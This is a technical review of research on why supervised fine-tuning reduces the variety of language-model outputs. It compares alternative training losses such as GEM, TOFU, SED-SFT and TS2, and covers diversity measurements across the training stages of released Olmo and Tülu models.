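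For the largest model, annotation-anchored training recovered about 85% of the variety that ordinary SFT removed. The model's average accuracy on nine reasoning and knowledge tests was 62.3%, compared with 62.4% after ordinary SFT. The gain in variety largely disappeared when the model wrote stories without tags. It also largely disappeared when Springer and colleagues used tags in fine-tuning but not in pretraining, so a developer can't simply apply the method to an existing base model.

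These figures are weaker evidence that the problem grows with model size. Ordinary SFT reduced entropy by 1.38 in the smallest model, 1.83 in the middle one and 1.68 in the largest. The largest model also wrote slightly more varied stories after SFT than the smallest did.

Annotation-anchored training avoids the drop in variety by not learning part of the dataset distribution. Its outputs would count as over-dispersed relative to narrow fine-tuning data. A developer may want this when a dataset is meant to teach helpful answers but happens to contain only a few kinds of story.

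### Why more examples increase variety in one case and reduce it in another

Training on more examples made the outputs of most of Skobelev and colleagues' survey models more varied, but made those of Springer and colleagues' models less varied. These results are compatible if models move towards the diversity of their training data. Most of the survey models started out much more uniform than the people whose answers they learned, whereas a base model starts with a wide range of stories from its pretraining text, and an instruction dataset probably contains a narrower range.

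Springer and colleagues tested this explanation by varying the number of topics and personas in the training data. They used SimpleStories, a collection of 2 million short stories by GPT-4o-mini, labeled by features such as topic and persona (the kind of narrator). They made training sets of about 200,000 stories with 5, 14 or 48 equally common topics, which have entropies of 2.3, 3.8 and 5.6 bits. They made similar sets with 8, 12 or 23 personas, and fine-tuned the 2.5-billion-parameter model on each set.

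With ordinary SFT, models trained on less varied stories wrote less varied stories. Annotation-anchored training was much less sensitive to the data, and the variety of personas hardly changed. The training sets were about the same size and the loss function was the same, so neither can explain why some SFT models produced more varied output than others.

The effect of dataset size also helps distinguish the two explanations for narrowing. If a model is narrow because it has seen too few examples, more examples should make it more varied. Qwen3.5 2B followed this pattern in the surveys once it had passed its worst point. If a model is narrow because its data is narrow, more examples should bring it closer to that narrow target, which matches what happened to the stories after training on Tulu 3.

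But narrow data can't explain why Qwen3.5 2B's answers became less varied in the first place. They began about as varied as those of people on the General Social Survey, and fine-tuning on a small sample of those people's answers temporarily cut that variety by more than half. A developer with a small dataset could see the same effect even if the references were a fair sample of the population.

The explanation is also less certain for Tulu 3 than for SimpleStories, because it depends on how varied the Tulu 3 responses to story requests are. No Robots and OpenAssistant, two of the human-written datasets described earlier, supply about 1.8% of the examples. Much of the rest is maths, code, safety data and model-written text, so the models may have learned their storytelling habits from a small and unusual part of the dataset.

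The SimpleStories experiment also does not show that SFT reproduces the full variety of its data. A model's outputs could become more varied whenever its data did, yet always be somewhat less varied than the data. Dividing the collision probability of the model's topics by that of the training topics would show any shortfall.

The effect of model size needs a separate test, since none of the survey models had more than about 4 billion parameters. Researchers could fine-tune base models of several sizes on two datasets with the same open-ended prompts, one with references written by many people and the other with references written by a single language model. If larger models matched the diversity of each dataset more closely, their narrowness after ordinary instruction tuning would come from the data. If they ended up narrower than both datasets, the training would be at least partly responsible.

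## Training experiments that replace the cross-entropy loss

Researchers can also keep the references fixed and change the loss. If the same model's outputs become more varied under another loss, this can suggest that cross-entropy training failed to match the data distribution, but it doesn't prove it. The new loss may favor a flatter distribution than the data has, or the model may learn less from the data under that loss.

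### GEM: taking probability from the likeliest tokens

GEM is the alternative that Li and colleagues proposed because they think cross-entropy pushes probability towards a one-hot target. For a reference token *y*, its loss is

$$\ell_{\text{GEM}} = -\log p(y) + \sum_a \tilde p(a)\log p(a), \qquad \tilde p(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\beta}}$$

Here *p̃* is a copy of the model's own distribution, sharpened as if by sampling at temperature β. Li and colleagues set β to 0.7. Each update has three steps:

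1. Compute the sharpened copy and hold it fixed.
2. Raise the reference token's raw score by one minus its sharpened probability.
3. Lower every other token's score by its own sharpened probability.

Cross-entropy does the same with the unsharpened probabilities. Suppose the model gives openings A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the sharpened probabilities are 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. A reference that opens with B then lowers A's score by 0.69 instead of 0.60, and C's by 0.05 instead of 0.10. Sharpening therefore shifts the decrease toward the more likely alternatives. At β = 0 the whole decrease falls on the most likely token, and updates stop once the reference token is the most likely one.

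Li and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B's responses to 100 questions, with 32 responses per question, before and after fine-tuning on UltraFeedback. Self-BLEU in the table measures how much the wording of a model's responses overlaps, so 100 minus Self-BLEU measures variety.

| Model | Distinct n-grams within a response | 100 − Self-BLEU | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, with five worked examples in the prompt | 23.3 | 73.6 | 14.2 |
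| Cross-entropy | 22.5 | 71.1 | 13.9 |
| GEM | 25.8 | 75.4 | 15.4 |

Cross-entropy reduced diversity by only 2% to 3% on each measure, and GEM raised it above the base model's level. Li and colleagues suspect that the worked examples slightly restricted the base model.

GEM did little harm to quality. A reward model scored a single GEM response higher than GPT-4's 24.9% of the time, compared with 24.5% for cross-entropy. When the reward model first picked the best of 32 responses, the figures were 50.4% and 47.3%. Average performance on six standard tests fell from the base model's by 0.3 points with GEM and 1.5 points with cross-entropy.

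### GEM has the same gradient as temperature-scaled cross-entropy

Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM is closer to cross-entropy than its formula suggests. Let *d* be the distribution of reference tokens at some position, and let δ with subscripts *ij* be 1 when *i* and *j* are the same token and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the GEM loss with respect to token *j*'s raw score is

$$\sum_i (\tilde p_i - d_i)(\delta_{ij} - p_j) = \tilde p_j - d_j$$

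The terms in *p* with subscript *j* cancel because *p̃* and *d* both add up to one. Now take ordinary cross-entropy, but compute it on the sharpened probabilities and multiply it by β. Its derivative is

$$-\beta\sum_i d_i\,\frac{1}{\beta}\,(\delta_{ij} - \tilde p_j) = \tilde p_j - d_j$$

The two losses therefore produce identical updates. GEM trains the model so that its samples at temperature β would match the data, and developers then sample from it at a different temperature.

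The updates balance when *p̃* equals *d*, so GEM's optimum is proportional to *d* raised to the power β, as Li and colleagues also derived. If annotators use three openings 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, a GEM model with β = 0.7 produces them about 53%, 32% and 15% of the time, which lowers the collision probability from 0.46 to 0.40. A cross-entropy model that had learned the 60/30/10 split would produce the same distribution at a temperature of 1/0.7, or 1.43. With enough data, the two losses therefore lead to distributions that differ only in temperature, and the GEM model is over-dispersed at temperature 1.

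Sampling at a higher temperature could explain much of GEM's extra variety. Another possible cause is that GEM training ends before the model fully fits the reference. If the reference token already has a probability of 0.9 and two others have 0.05 each, cross-entropy raises the reference's score by 0.10 and GEM raises it by only 0.03. On an isolated prompt, a model trained with either loss would eventually memorise the one reference, but a GEM run of ordinary length would keep more of the base model's alternatives.

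Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that GEM can reach parameters that cross-entropy followed by a temperature change would not, because in practice training stops before the optimum. This is plausible, and Li and colleagues found that GEM moved the parameters less far from the base model. A shorter or gentler cross-entropy run might do the same.

Li and colleagues also varied β while sampling every model at temperature 0.6. By the equivalence, a GEM model at its optimum behaves like a cross-entropy model sampled at temperature 0.6/β.

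| β | Equivalent cross-entropy temperature | Win rate, one response | Win rate, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 24.7% | 47.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 24.7% | 48.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 24.8% | 49.4% |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 24.9% | 50.4% |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 24.3% | 50.1% |

A temperature sweep of one cross-entropy model might well give the same curve, but they did not run one.

### TOFU: more weight on poorly predicted tokens

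Klypa and Cherednichenko combine GEM with focal loss, which comes from image recognition and gives less weight to examples that a model already predicts well:

$$\ell_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p(y))^{\gamma}\log p(y)$$

For a single reference, the focal update is the cross-entropy update multiplied by

$$g(p) = (1-p)^{\gamma} - \gamma\,p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p$$

where *p* is the reference token's probability. With γ = 3, the setting they chose, the factor is about 1.29 at *p* = 0.1, 0.38 at 0.5 and 0.004 at 0.9.

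This weighting means that focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. Under cross-entropy, the gradients from common and rare references cancel when the model's probabilities match the true proportions. Focal loss shrinks the gradients from references the model already gives a high probability, which are mostly the common ones, so the gradients cancel at a more even split. For the 60/30/10 openings and γ = 3, that split is about 46%, 35% and 19%. Its average focal loss is 0.25, compared with 0.31 for a forecast of the true proportions. More data would bring a model closer to the flatter forecast.

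The TOFU loss multiplies the GEM update by the focal factor:

$$\ell_{\text{TOFU}} = -\,g(p(y))\,\beta\log\tilde p(y)$$

The factor *g* stays fixed during each update, and β is 0.8. Klypa and Cherednichenko intend the temperature scaling to reduce forgetting and the weighting to stop the model neglecting rare patterns.

Six models were fine-tuned for one pass over the Alpaca dataset by training a small set of added weights. Each model then wrote ten responses per prompt at temperature 1. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored the quality of the responses from 0 to 5. The table shows the results for Olmo 2 13B, which had no earlier post-training.

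| Olmo 2 13B | Self-BLEU, story endings | Quality | Self-BLEU, short questions | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.3 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 24.5 | 4.8 | 45.0 | 4.3 |
| Focal loss | 15.9 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.6 | 27.0 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 11.9 | 4.6 | 21.3 | 4.1 |
| λ-PR, another weighted loss | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

Cross-entropy narrowed this model far more than it narrowed Llama 3.1 8B in the GEM experiment. The model and dataset don't explain the difference. When Klypa and Cherednichenko trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, as Li and colleagues did in the GEM experiment, its Self-BLEU on short questions rose from 12.2 to 42.8. Li and colleagues measured a rise from 26.4 to 28.9. The two groups used different questions and prompted the base model differently, so neither result is a general estimate of how much cross-entropy narrows a model.

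The last row shows how easily a loss can increase variety by making the text worse. TOFU harms the text less, but the harm is still visible in an example. Asked ten times for a funny joke, a Mistral model trained with cross-entropy gave one joke about atoms three times and one about a chicken at a séance four times. The version trained with TOFU repeated itself less, but several of its jokes had garbled or meaningless punchlines. Sampling an ordinary model at a higher temperature often has the same effect.

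On maths, TOFU made models more likely to find a correct answer at least once in sixteen attempts. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did so on 88.0% of grade-school problems when trained with TOFU, compared with 81.7% when trained with cross-entropy. Its average success rate per attempt was lower with TOFU, at 46.8% compared with 60.1%.

### SED-SFT: encouraging variety only at open positions

A simpler way to protect variety is to add an entropy bonus to the cross-entropy loss. When Li and colleagues tried this, the model inserted stray fragments of code and foreign words into its answers. They blame the entropy gradient, which grows without limit as a token's probability approaches zero. Klypa and Cherednichenko show that the gradient with respect to the log probability, which is what implementations compute, shrinks to zero instead.

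With a bonus of weight 0.1, the value Li and colleagues chose, the optimum gives each token that the data never uses a probability of exp(−10 − *H*), where *H* is the entropy at that position. Each of these probabilities is tiny, but Llama 3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so even if the data always used one particular token, the others would together have about 23% of the probability at the optimum.

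Raising entropy uniformly may not be useful even when the text remains readable. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that an entropy bonus raised token entropy without improving the chance of solving a problem within 32 attempts.

Chen and colleagues therefore apply a penalty only where several continuations look plausible. In a maths solution, the next symbol of a formula may have one sensible value, while the start of a new step may have many. SED-SFT works as follows:

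1. At each position, add up the probabilities of the model's two likeliest tokens.
2. Check whether the total is below a threshold, which Chen and colleagues set so that about 30% of positions in a sample of the training data qualify.
3. At those positions, add a penalty that is smallest when the reference token has a probability of one half.

$$\ell_{\text{SED}} = -\log p(y) + M\left(p(y)-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

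*M* is 1 at the selected positions and 0 elsewhere. Chen and colleagues call the penalty an entropy term, but it depends only on the reference token's probability, not on how the remaining probability is spread over other tokens. Differentiating the loss shows that the penalty multiplies the cross-entropy update by (1 − *p*)(1 + 2*p*). This factor is never negative, so the method never pushes the model away from the reference. The factor falls from 1 at *p* = 0.5 to 0.28 at *p* = 0.9, so the method acts like a milder focal loss.

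Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models on 20,000 examples, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. The table shows average accuracy on eight maths benchmarks.

| Loss | Qwen2.5-Math 7B after SFT | After reinforcement learning | Llama 3.2 3B after SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 43.3 | 56.0 | 22.3 | 35.7 |
| GEM | 40.9 | 55.5 | 20.6 | 32.7 |
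| SED-SFT | 42.3 | 57.2 | 22.0 | 37.7 |

SED-SFT lowered accuracy slightly at first but raised it by one to two points after reinforcement learning, perhaps because there were more kinds of solution to reinforce. Variety alone didn't guarantee this gain. On competition problems, GEM's Self-BLEU, which is lower when solutions are more varied, was 38.5, compared with 43.1 for cross-entropy and 35.6 for SED-SFT. Yet GEM's final accuracy was lower than cross-entropy's with both models.

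The gain also depended on the settings. Chen and colleagues tried six on the Llama model: two scored below cross-entropy, two were within 0.1 points of it, and two were clearly better. They give no diversity figures for the models before fine-tuning, so it isn't clear how much diversity cross-entropy removed.

### TS2: training with one probability rule and testing with another

Language models normally turn raw scores into probabilities with softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and rescales the results to add up to one. During training, TS2 instead uses sparsemax, which subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero. For scores of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.5, the threshold is 0.4 and the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Softmax would give about 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26.

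The sparsemax loss trains the sparsemax probabilities to match the references. Once the reference token leads every other by at least one point, sparsemax gives it a probability of one and the update stops. At test time, Xu and colleagues return to softmax, under which a one-point lead makes a token only 2.7 times as likely as its rival. Tens of thousands of irrelevant tokens would then share much of the probability, so they add a penalty:

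$$\ell_{\text{TS2}} = \ell_{\text{sparsemax}} - \alpha\log\sum_{a\in S}p(a)$$

*S* contains the reference and every token with a positive sparsemax probability, and *p* is the softmax probability. A plain sparsemax loss, without the penalty, had a win rate of 12.9%, compared with 33.1% for TS2.

But the penalty also weakens the mechanism that stops training. Xu and colleagues note that when the reference is the only token left in *S*, the penalty becomes ordinary cross-entropy multiplied by α. They set α to 0.25 for Llama 3.1 8B, so cross-entropy training in effect continues at a quarter of its usual strength.

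The table shows their results for that model after three passes over UltraFeedback. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems.

| Loss | 100 − Self-BLEU | Win rate, best of 2 | Win rate, best of 32 | HumanEval, one attempt | HumanEval, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 47.0 | 19.9% | 29.8% | 24.6% | 72.6% |
| GEM | 49.8 | 20.3% | 31.5% | 31.9% | 83.4% |
| TS2 | 53.9 | 19.4% | 33.1% | 32.8% | 87.0% |

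TS2's advantage in chat appeared only when the reward model had many responses to choose from. In code, much of the single-attempt gain in the table may come from an unusually weak baseline. With almost the same training and sampling settings, Li and colleagues' cross-entropy model solved 32.7% of the problems in one attempt, about as many as their GEM model. Xu and colleagues did not measure the base model's diversity in this test.

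### What each loss would learn from unlimited data

The next table compares all these losses on the 60/30/10 openings. It shows where the average updates balance, and how far one update raises the score of a reference token that has a probability of 0.9 when two other tokens have 0.05 each. The SED-SFT results are for a position selected for the penalty.

| Loss | A / B / C at the balance point | Collision probability | Push on the reference at 0.9 |
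|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 60% / 30% / 10% | 0.46 | 0.100 |
| SED-SFT | 56% / 33% / 11% | 0.43 | 0.028 |
| GEM, β = 0.7 | 53% / 32% / 15% | 0.40 | 0.031 |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 46% / 35% / 19% | 0.37 | 0.0004 |
| TOFU | 45% / 35% / 20% | 0.36 | 0.0002 |
| TS2, α = 0.25 | 43% / 32% / 26% | 0.35 | 0.025 |

All five alternatives favour a flatter distribution than the annotators', and all of them slow learning once the model is confident. Either property would make outputs more varied even if cross-entropy training had matched the annotators' distribution perfectly. Flattening could still help a developer with a small dataset, since it might offset the overconfidence that comes from memorising single references. None of the four studies that introduced these methods tested this by comparing a model's collision probability with its target's.

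### Did any study tune the temperature for cross-entropy?

None of the four papers set the sampling temperature separately for each loss. Li and colleagues and Xu and colleagues sampled chat and code at a temperature of 0.6 throughout, while Chen and colleagues used 0.7 on three benchmarks and 1.0 on the other five. Sharing a temperature doesn't make the comparison neutral when one loss has changed the scale of the scores the model gives to tokens.

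For writing, Klypa and Cherednichenko used a sampling temperature of 1 with every loss. For maths, they lowered it to 0.3 for GEM and TOFU, whose results were unstable at 1, but kept it at 1 for the cross-entropy baseline. TOFU's better coverage therefore can't simply come from a higher temperature, but a different temperature might also have improved the cross-entropy results.

Li and colleagues reject raising the temperature because it moves probability to nonsensical tokens. The equivalence implies that GEM's optimum does the same. A proper test would sweep the temperature for each loss and compare quality at equal diversity.

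Another group's comparison suggests that GEM's benefits don't always transfer. In *Beyond Distribution Matching*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B for one pass on UltraFeedback with several losses.

| Model | MATH-500, one attempt | MATH-500, four attempts | Code, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 48.1% | 71.2% | 58.9% |
| Cross-entropy | 28.0% | 54.9% | 56.0% |
| GEM | 22.2% | 47.7% | 37.0% |

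GEM did worse than cross-entropy even with four attempts per problem, where variety should help. Sampling at too high a temperature could produce this pattern. The figures come from one training seed and one temperature per benchmark, so they don't rule out better results with other settings.

### Responses that neither the data nor the base model contains

Each of these losses uses only the recorded references and the probabilities the model already has. If no reference opens with C and the base model almost never does either, there is almost no probability on C for the loss to preserve. Flattening gives some probability to every unused token, but it doesn't favor tokens that begin sensible answers over those that begin nonsensical ones.

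Methods that use the base model as an explicit guide also cannot add an answer to which the base model gave almost no probability. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LP-SFT*, exclude the reference token and train the model to keep the base model's relative probabilities among the likeliest remaining tokens. *Beyond Distribution Matching* uses a looser rule that penalises the model only when the gap between two of those tokens becomes smaller than it was in the base model. Both methods can protect an alternative that the base model already ranks highly. On Qwen3 4B, both scored well above plain cross-entropy in maths and code.

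These losses also cannot undo a skewed selection of references. In the earlier example, annotators wrote 50% paragraphs, 30% lists and 20% anecdotes, and reviewers' selections produced a dataset of 45%, 48% and 7%. GEM's optimum for that dataset is about 43%, 45% and 12%. Anecdotes regain a little of their original share, but lists are still the most common form because the loss doesn't use the drafts that reviewers rejected.

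## Measurements of released models before and after fine-tuning

Some developers release a model's weights after every stage of training, so outside researchers can sample from each version and see at which stages the responses become less varied. The Allen Institute for AI does this for Olmo 3, its predecessor Olmo 2, and Tülu 3, a family built on Llama 3.1.

### Where Olmo 3 loses semantic diversity

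Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B, all trained from the same base model. Think models write out their reasoning before answering, Instruct models answer directly, and RL-Zero models are trained with reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO first. Each model wrote 16 responses to every prompt in 15 tasks, including maths, code, news summaries, stories and contested questions. The researchers deleted the reasoning before measuring diversity, so the figures cover only final answers. The table shows the change in average embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's average distance.

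| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct both end up with about a third of the base model's diversity, but nearly all of Think's loss occurs at SFT. Karouzos and colleagues link the difference to the reference responses. Two related reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the Think references, while the 2.2 million Instruct examples came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. On this account, DPO reduced Think's diversity only slightly because there was little left to remove after SFT.

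Individual tasks don't always follow the averages. In the paper's results, Think-SFT is more diverse than Instruct-SFT on two of the 15 tasks, IFEval (0.191 against 0.172) and WildBench (0.160 against 0.129), although the text describes it as less diverse on all 15. On one set of news summaries, the Instruct line's diversity fell far more at DPO (from 0.223 to 0.075) than at SFT (from 0.279 to 0.223).

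The less varied models also wrote much better stories, according to a judge model. It chose the final Think and Instruct models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time, while RL-Zero's stories won only about half of their comparisons. RL-Zero may have kept its variety partly because its training changed its writing so little.

### Wording, meaning and wrong answers

Diversity of wording and diversity of meaning diverged most on stories. From the base model to the final Think model, semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a length-adjusted measure of distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 to 0.80. This lexical measure rose on ten of the 15 tasks and fell on five, four of them maths or coding. It pools the words of all sixteen responses, so repetition within a response lowers the score. Some of the rise on stories may therefore come from the Think model repeating itself less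 within each story, rather than from greater differences between stories.

A model can also look varied because it makes many different mistakes. To account for this, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among only the correct responses on six tasks with verifiable answers. On IFEval, which tests whether responses obey instructions about format, 83% of the drop in diversity remained. The share was 57% to 64% on three sets of maths problems, 38% on the coding benchmark MBPP, and less than 10% on HumanEval, another coding benchmark. So most of the variety lost on HumanEval came from incorrect programs.

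Developers gain less from combining several attempts when a model's answers vary less, even when the answers are correct. On grade-school maths, taking the most common of sixteen answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by 0.4. Think was already right 93% of the time on a single attempt, so it had much less room to improve.

### Why the two Olmo lines are hard to compare

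The Instruct model's SFT started from the Think model that had already been through SFT, not from the base model, and recovered a median of 40% of the diversity lost in that earlier round. The 38% loss is therefore the net result of two rounds of SFT, and Instruct training straight from the base model might have produced a different figure. Diversity fell in the first round and rose in the second, although both used the same kind of loss function, on different datasets.

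The datasets also differ in more than the number of teachers, since the Instruct data includes examples of calling software functions and has no reasoning traces. Karouzos and colleagues tried to rule out the reasoning format as a cause by having Think models answer without reasoning, and concluded that diversity didn't recover. But in their own figures for the news summaries mentioned above, the Think model's diversity after SFT was 0.249 without reasoning, up from 0.083 with it and close to the base model's 0.279. However, summary quality dropped sharply when the final Think model answered without reasoning, so the extra diversity may consist largely of bad summaries.

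Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 can exaggerate the loss of diversity. Suppose a base model splits evenly between two answers and its fine-tuned version splits 80/20. At a temperature of 1, the chance that two responses differ falls from 50% to 32%, a loss of 36%. At 0.6, the base model still splits evenly, but the fine-tuned model splits about 91/9, and the loss grows to 67%.

### The branching factor

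Embedding distance compares whole responses. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, instead measure how many plausible choices a model has at each token. Their branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy per token:

$$B(x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\,H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *H* is the entropy of the whole response in nats. A branching factor of 2 means the text is as unpredictable as a fair coin flip at every token.

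Yang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per prompt at a temperature of 1 and a top-p cut-off of 0.9. Base models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families had branching factors two to five times as high as their released chat versions. At the start of a response the difference could be tenfold, for example 12 versus 1.2, so a chat model's responses to the same prompt often begin in nearly the same way.

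These comparisons combine SFT with preference training, but Yang and colleagues measured each stage separately in three other pipelines, using a story-writing task. In Olmo 2 7B, SFT reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13B version, DPO reduced it more than SFT did, by 25.6% compared with 14.9%. In a public pipeline from the RLHFlow project, the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after SFT, then to 2.17 after either DPO or a common form of reinforcement learning.

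Small differences in the branching factor compound with each token. Over ten tokens, a branching factor of 4.05 corresponds to about 1.2 million effective continuations, and one of 2.35 to about 5,100. Many of those continuations may differ only in wording, so a fall in the branching factor doesn't show how much variety of meaning a model has lost.

The branching factor also tends to fall as a response gets longer, in both base and chat models, because each new token narrows what can follow. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a response with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again. A model can therefore have a lower average just because it writes longer answers, although length can't explain a gap at the first few tokens.

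### How much of the fall happens at SFT

Researchers were asking which stage is responsible before these models existed. In *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a series of models in a controlled setup and measured diversity after each step. They distinguished the spread of next-token predictions from the variety of finished outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. According to Karouzos and colleagues, this work attributes the collapse in creative tasks to the reward step.

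Most measurements from 2026 suggest that the loss of diversity comes from SFT. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, sampled ten responses per prompt from Olmo 2 7B at a temperature of 1. They fed the responses one after another to a separate base model and recorded how hard the last one was to predict from the rest. They multiplied this figure by a measure of how plausible each response was on its own, so that nonsense would not count as diverse.

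In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) used much simpler prompts, such as "Name a tree", and told the models to reply in one word. Each version of a model answered each of 96 such prompts 20 times. One-word answers can be matched exactly, so the results don't depend on how an embedding model measures similarity. The first row of the table gives Khoriaty and colleagues' score, and the other rows give Parikh's answer entropy in bits.

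| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 7B, general instructions | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, one-word answers | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| Olmo 3 7B, one-word answers | 3.04 | 1.87 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
| Tülu 3 8B, one-word answers | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |

SFT accounts for about three quarters or more of the total fall in every row. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found a similar pattern in two Olmo 3 and two Tülu 3 models. For most open-ended prompts, 50 responses to the same prompt already had an average cosine similarity above 0.7 after SFT, and later stages raised it only slightly. The comparison didn't include base models, so it doesn't measure how much diversity SFT itself removed.

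The size of the first step is uncertain, partly because base models don't reliably answer questions. Parikh sampled them by letting them continue raw text, and some of their variety came from failing to answer, which raises the measured entropy. A small sample lowers it, since 20 answers can't have an entropy above 4.32 bits however varied the model is.

### Preferences the base model already had

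A model that starts giving the same answer after SFT may already have favoured that answer. Parikh took about six answers per category that were popular among 105 released models and checked how each base model ranked them. The base models ranked the most popular answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. SFT didn't raise that percentage, but in Olmo 3.1 32B it raised the popular answer's share of the probability among the candidates from 44% to 58%.

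*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) tested Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 on 15 random-choice tasks, such as picking a number. SFT quickly moved the models to a distribution that the paper traces to the base model, and each later training stage concentrated probability further.

Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 LIMA examples and 30 metaphors about unrelated topics, then asked it for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. For four of the five topics, one image was clearly the most common, although the fine-tuning data contained none of these images. In further runs, they added a single metaphor for each topic.

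| Image in the added metaphor | Share of outputs that used it |
|---|---|
| The model's existing favourite | 48% to 92% |
| Its sixth most common image | 1% to 12% |
| A food, which it had never used | None took hold |

After training on "Time is a sandwich", the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT data can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their results support this only for rare examples, because the model did learn an implausible metaphor for time when the dataset contained five to seven copies. Real SFT datasets can repeat a habit thousands of times. SFT may have introduced a new habit in one of Parikh's comparisons. When asked to pick any word, the Olmo 3.1 32B base model never chose "serendipity" in 199 answers, but after SFT it was the most common choice, at 14%.

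Yang and colleagues studied the question without training any model. Whenever a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model gave no next token a high probability, a smaller instruction-tuned model supplied one word. After a few such words, mostly near the start, the base model's branching factor fell too. A base model can therefore produce predictable assistant text once it has the right opening. This doesn't show that SFT leaves the rest of the distribution unchanged, since the opening words came from a tuned model.

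### Valid tokens that models rarely choose

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines 14 models to find out why changing the decoding settings doesn't restore variety. It identifies two problems with next-token probabilities. Poor order calibration means a model ranks some valid tokens below invalid ones. Poor shape calibration means it puts most of the probability on a few valid tokens and leaves very little for the others.

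To test whether the model ranked valid tokens above invalid ones, they tried each candidate token, let the model finish the response greedily, and used a judge model to check whether the result was valid. Valid and invalid tokens were mixed far down the ranking, so a rule that keeps only the most likely tokens must either drop valid ones or let invalid ones in. Sampling only from tokens judged valid for the first two steps, and normally after that, gave an embedding diversity of 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cut-off rule when at least 80% of responses had to be valid.

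A model can rank every valid token above every invalid one and still lose variety by spreading probability unevenly among the valid tokens. Suppose a model has to pick a random digit, the ten digits fill the top ten places in its ranking, and each token has 63% of the probability of the one above it. The model picks a digit 99% of the time, but its choices are only as varied as an even choice among 5.6 digits. For three-digit strings, they are only as varied as an even choice among about 178 of the 1,000 possible strings. A higher temperature would even out the digits, but it would also make invalid tokens more likely. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions, this loss of variety grows exponentially with the number of steps at which the model has a real choice.

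Real models don't always have both problems. When prompted to name a random US state, one model ranked all the valid tokens above the invalid ones. Keeping exactly the right number of top-ranked tokens and tuning the temperature gave fully varied and fully valid answers.

These measures treat all valid responses as equally desirable. That is right for random digits, but people don't write every valid story equally often. A model that perfectly matched the distribution of human responses would have poor shape calibration if people strongly favoured some valid responses, and it would rank a valid but unusual word below any mistake that people made more often. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also do not establish which stage of training produces these problems.

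### Calibration before and after SFT

Checking calibration in the ordinary sense requires only one correct answer per question. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. An overconfident model repeats its most likely answer more often than its accuracy justifies.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled several answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first. To explain this, Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model that is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident could reduce its cross-entropy by lowering that confidence, so training should correct such errors when the correction is easy to learn.

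The same reasoning should apply to SFT, which uses the same loss, but the evidence is mixed. In one family of Mistral 7B models, Nakkiran and colleagues found that the SFT-only version stayed better calibrated than the version with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that models became overconfident on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, after SFT on Tülu 3 data. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) also finds that SFT can harm calibration on a multilingual version of MMLU.

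Both studies that found harm note that their test questions come from a different distribution than the SFT data. A proper loss encourages accurate probabilities on the data it is computed on, but doesn't guarantee them on exam questions that the data hardly covers. The results are therefore compatible with a model that has learned its references accurately. Both studies also found that label smoothing, which reserves a little probability for tokens other than the reference, reduced calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy.

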